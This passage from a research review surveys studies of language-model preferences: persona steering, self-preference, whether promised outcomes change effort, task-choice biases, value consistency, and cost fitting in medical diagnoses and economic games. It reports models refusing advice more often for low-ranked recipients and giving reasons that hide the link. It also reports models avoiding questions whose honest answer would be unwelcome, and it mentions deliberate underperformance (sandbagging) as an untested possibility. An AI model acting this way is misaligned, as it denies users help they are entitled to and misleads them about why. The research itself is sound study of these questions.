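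Gilg and colleagues altered this activity to find out whether it affects choices. They strengthened the pattern that the probe had found while Gemma read one task, and weakened it while Gemma read the other. Gemma chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the direction of the change. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. The same intervention worked with six other personas, moving the choice rate from about 5% to 95% on average.

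The intervention worked best in Gemma's middle layers. The team also copied activity from one run into another and found that the marker ending the user's turn plays an important part in the choice, again mainly in those layers. Gemma seems to compute much of its choice while processing the prompt, before it generates any text. This task is easier than keeping a secret word, because the prompt contains both options and the model doesn't have to retain a choice it has never written down.

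These results suggest that Gemma has a separate ranking of options for each context. Its personas partly share a representation of how good an option is, but they rank different options highest. Gilg and colleagues found no clear evidence of a further set of preferences shared by all the personas.

The evidence from Qwen is weaker. The probe predicted Qwen's choices, but altering Qwen's internal activity had no comparable effect on them. A probe trained on Qwen's assistant persona also didn't work on a version that the team had trained to be a sadist, and a probe trained on the sadist didn't work on the assistant. Personas created by training may therefore share less than personas created by a prompt. Larger models may also keep their personas more separate, although two models are too few to tell.

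### Preferring whatever it is told it is

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found a preference that a single line in the prompt could reverse. The researchers gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. In ChatGPT's public interface, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Gemini in 98% of answers. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where the model wasn't told what it was, the figure was 53%, close to chance.

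The team then added a line telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and the figure rose to 94%. When they told it that it was Gemini instead, the figure fell to 0.2%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly behaved the same way, but it became roughly neutral between the two names when told it was GPT. Models also favoured "Kingo", an invented model, when the prompt gave them that name.

Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, partly because telling Gemini to be neutral and unbiased didn't reduce the effect. That is suggestive, but a model could ignore the instruction and keep playing a character who likes itself. The test also measures associations between words rather than choices between outcomes.

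Even so, the result shows how a fixed rule can produce a ranking that changes. Someone who always supports the local football team will seem to change her mind every time she moves, though her rule stays the same. A researcher who gave GPT-4o the same identity in every prompt would find a strong, very consistent preference for one company's model. The researcher would have to vary that identity to discover that GPT-4o preferred whichever model the prompt said it was.

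## 2025–2026: whether fitted preferences predict what models do

Tests of wording, context and persona compare one set of a model's choices with another. A ranking could pass all of them without influencing anything else the model does, just as a dog show judge can rank dogs consistently without wanting to own any of them.

A model's ranking of outcomes can affect its work only if the model connects the work to an outcome and works better when that outcome ranks higher. Economists tend to assume that people do this, since someone who wants a bonus will usually work for it. The assumption is less safe for language models, because developers train them to give good answers regardless of what those answers lead to.

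### Offering models what they prefer

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They started with the rankings that had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, which covered political policies, rescuing animals, and rescuing people from different countries and religions. They then told each of the same seven models that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won.

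Each model wrote pairs of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. It was promised an outcome from the top third of its own ranking for one piece in each pair, and an outcome from the bottom third for the other. Three language models that couldn't see the outcomes voted on which piece was better. Zhou and Ackerman made other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

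| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Help for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Appeal to try hard | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the preferred outcome is small. A plain appeal to try hard improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference, and neither did a larger gap in utility between the two outcomes. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt that offered nothing.

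The result for harmful causes complicates this by showing that a consequence named in the prompt can affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The outcomes in the main test were milder. Three of the four lists contained only rescues, so even their low-ranked outcomes were good. A wider range of outcomes might have had an effect, although the lack of any trend within the range tested counts against this. They didn't test the most capable models because it would have cost too much.

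### Advice, refusals and reading questions

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked at a wider range of behaviour in five models, whose names they withheld. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately asked it to rank 36 of them in a single answer. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

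In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to donate to. The correlations between the models' advice and their preferences were 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. But "Which should I donate to?" is nearly the same question as "Which do you prefer?" The prompt for paired advice also described the decision as subjective, and Slama and colleagues note that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

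More surprisingly, all five models refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of them also gave different reasons depending on the recipient's rank. They said the choice was a personal one in 96–99% of refusals about the most preferred quarter of recipients, but in only 51–61% of refusals about the least preferred quarter, where they more often said that they had to stay neutral. A user who received one of these refusals could not tell that it was related to the model's ranking.

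Performance on a fixed task is a harder test of fitted preferences. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for one of the recipients. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

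The team found no significant effect on longer tasks that required web searches or computer security skills. However, the larger set had only 1,325 attempts each for preferred recipients and for the others. If four attempts in five succeed, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so an effect as small as the one on the reading questions would probably have gone unnoticed.

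Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may override the preferences, in which case they could reappear wherever that training is weaker. Or the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which affect what a model recommends but not how hard it works. The results so far fit both. The tests also kept reasoning to a minimum, so they don't show whether a model would plan to do badly on purpose (sandbagging).

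### Making models do the task they choose

In the two studies above, the researchers fixed the task and varied what would follow from it. *AI Revealed Preferences*, by Sam Wang, Sofiia Lobanova and colleagues, instead let 20 models choose between tasks. Each model had to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then start work on it. The team used three kinds of choice:

1. *A short or a long version of the same task.* One version had twice as many items as the other, from 5 against 10 up to 80 against 160 for most tasks. Three tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues.
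2. *Two questions.* The team took 180 real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories. They added 20 "leisure" questions, written to fit the essays that models produce when they can write about anything.
3. *Two professional tasks.* These came from GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks, and covered nine sectors of the economy.

When output length was the same, models were usually more likely to choose the short version if the task was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues see this as a preference that nobody trained for, since developers want models to do tedious work. The models may instead have been avoiding mistakes. Converting 160 temperatures gives twice as many chances for error as converting 80, whereas a crossword clue has no single right answer.

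Nearly every model ranked the leisure questions first, followed by requests to explain a concept. Requests for product recommendations and moral judgements ranked low for all 20 models. Among the professional tasks, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, though the models agreed less on these tasks than on the questions.

The team also had the models label questions for features such as clarity, obscenity and whether an honest answer would be unwelcome. They reported each feature's effect on a question's score in Elo points, the chess unit for Bradley–Terry scores, in which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. A high chance of an unwelcome answer lowered a question's score by 310 points. If two questions were otherwise equally attractive, a model would choose the one likely to have an unwelcome answer about 14% of the time.

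The team calls this "covert sycophancy". The aversion appeared in all 20 models, but its size depended on whose labels were used for the questions. The main analysis used each model's own labels, and these often differed between models. A model that avoids an awkward question when it has an alternative may still answer it honestly when it has none, as is usual in a chat.

Anthropic publishes similar tests of its Claude models in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, those tests cover only five features of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it gives the model.

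### How much the order matters

The Bradley–Terry fit included a term for position bias, so the reported preferences are adjusted for it. The table shows this bias as the chance that a model would pick its favoured position if two options were equally attractive.

| Models | Questions | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average without reasoning | 79% | 92% |
| Average with reasoning | 63% | 64% |
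| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% (first) | 99.6% (first) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% (second) | 98% (second) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% (second) | 55% (first) |

A single choice by Llama 3.3 70B between two professional tasks therefore gives almost no information about the tasks unless one is far more attractive than the other. The bias was usually weaker in models that reasoned before choosing.

Position bias also affects the claim that more capable models are more coherent. On the Quora questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67), and the correlation weakened only slightly when the team left out the models with the strongest position bias. On the professional tasks, leaving them out weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. The team prefers the results with every model included, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That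 is reasonable for predicting choices, but less so for learning whether capable models have better-organised preferences about work.

### Whether the choice costs the model anything

Economists usually trust revealed preferences more than stated ones because a person who chooses badly has to live with the result. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that choices in their experiments also have consequences, because a model has to do the task it chose.

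The analogy holds only in part. Someone who agrees to sort 160 words instead of 80 gives up some of her time. A model doesn't get tired, and the shorter task leaves it no free time, since the conversation ends either way. The team measures effort by the number of tokens a model produces and takes no position on whether models experience anything. The choice affects the user, who receives a different piece of work, but calling it a sacrifice for the model assumes that the model has something to lose.

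The team stopped each professional task after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose. Their choices may still have been affected by expecting to do the work, in which case the early stop does no harm to the experiment. A test would be to offer the same choices with no task to follow. Different answers would show that the expectation mattered, but unchanged answers could mean the models were either sincere in both cases or indifferent to the consequences in both.

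The design has a clearer advantage in that choosing a task is already an action, so the researchers don't have to assume that a model will work toward the outcomes it ranks highly. This may be why models show strong preferences about tasks but respond so little to promised outcomes. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *do llms have desires*, one researcher adds that a model's report of liking a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. Such a preference could be stable and useful to know about without being a desire for anything.

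### Ratings, choices and free answers

A model may also express different values when rating an answer, choosing between two and writing its own. Studies often combine results from these tasks into a single profile. To test whether this is justified, *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used the same 5,144 situations, from everyday conflicts to dilemmas about AI, for all three tasks. It scored the results on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values.

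GLM-4.7, for example, gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but when it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

The team tested 35 versions of open models, but only 17 gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. The typical version chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half a correct prediction. Ten of the 17 passed all the checks the team had set for a reliable relationship between ratings and choices.

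The team then ranked the ten values by how strongly they appeared in each kind of evidence. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. With only ten values, a single correlation has to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

*GYROval* (2026), another study of values in language models, highlights an even weaker result from the same data. Across 14 models, answers to a standard 40-item questionnaire had a median correlation of only 0.04 with the values in free answers. This comparison is less direct, however, because the questionnaire items don't describe the same situations.

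Poor measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Chetvergov and colleagues used other programs to identify the values expressed in free answers. Their main scoring method found values in only 53% of the answers, while the alternatives found them in 96–97%, and the methods often ranked different values first. The team therefore did not conclude that free answers and ratings share one profile. A weak correlation could mean that the models' values differ between formats or that the scoring programs are unreliable.

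One result did not depend on scoring values. When the team asked models to choose between their own earlier answer and answers written for the test, all 17 versions with enough data preferred their own. The median was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the other answer) to 1 (always choosing their own). This held even for models whose free answers expressed rather different values from their ratings. Perhaps a model assigns a higher probability to its own wording, which would make its choices very consistent even if it were not committed to any value.

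### Working backwards from diagnoses

Researchers can avoid questions about values altogether by fitting preferences to practical decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or another condition. The model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability p that the patient had the condition. The expected costs of its three options are

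diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed case

defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed case 5 and deferring 0.6. If the probability of disease, p, is 0.2, diagnosing has an expected penalty of 0.8 and ruling out a penalty of 1, so the model should defer. If p is 0.5, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.5, making it the best choice. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards from each model's decisions, using McFadden's logit rule to find the penalties that best explained them.

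The fitted costs matched 61–82% of decisions, depending on the model. When the team asked the models what costs they would use, the answers matched only 24–60%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the team had chosen them to match these decisions, and some decisions were easy to match because the models deferred nearly every time. But only the ratios between three costs could vary, so this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted costs matched 82% of decisions, while the model's general description of its own costs matched 24%.

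The fitted costs weren't stable either. In one version, the team added each model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt. The models then deferred less, which raised the fitted cost of deferring. The prompt contained no new information about the patient, so the change came from showing the models their own estimates.

Telling a model how much weight to give each kind of error worked only partly. Its fitted weights usually moved towards the requested ones, but they often fell short or overshot, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. A hospital that wanted a model to treat missed cases as five times worse than false alarms would have to check whether the model's decisions reflected that ratio.

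### Generous or far-sighted

Fitting preferences to behaviour again raises the problem that the same choice can come from different goals and different mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts, October 2026) addresses it with games in which a player's own interest conflicts with other goals.

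In one game, two players decide each round how many tokens to put into a common fund. Suppose each token costs the player 1, returns 0.4 to her and gives 0.8 to her partner. A selfish player who thinks only about the current round will contribute nothing, because she loses 0.6 on every token. But if her partner copies her previous move, each token she puts in will bring her another 0.8 in the next round, for a net gain of 0.2. A selfish player who knows this and plans ahead will contribute. A short-sighted player who cares equally about both players' money will also contribute.

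An observer can tell these two apart in the last round, when the selfish player stops contributing and the generous one continues. But if the observer assumes everyone plans ahead, a selfish player who never contributes will look spiteful, because she seems to give up money to keep her partner from gaining any.

Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and decision errors together. A player's preferences are the weights she gives to her own money, her partner's money, the gap between them and the environment. The model also allows for her planning only one round ahead, caring less about later rounds, repeating her last move out of habit and occasionally choosing at random. The team told the language models exactly how their partner would behave, which removes another source of uncertainty. They also varied the length and payoffs of the games so that different explanations would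 predict different moves.

They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in this game and two others, one about preventing a shared loss and one about using up a shared resource. Allowing for errors predicted choices left out of the fit better than assuming that the models planned perfectly. The team also gave the models 15 one-off choice tasks, mostly established tests of generosity, fairness or concern for the environment. Preferences fitted to those tasks did not consistently predict how the models played the games.

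Fits from one game helped predict choices in the others. This is better evidence of something stable than a high score within one kind of test, because the games reward different moves. But each fit describes habits as well as preferences. A model that tends to repeat its last move may do so in every game, so habit may explain some of the success in predicting choices across games.
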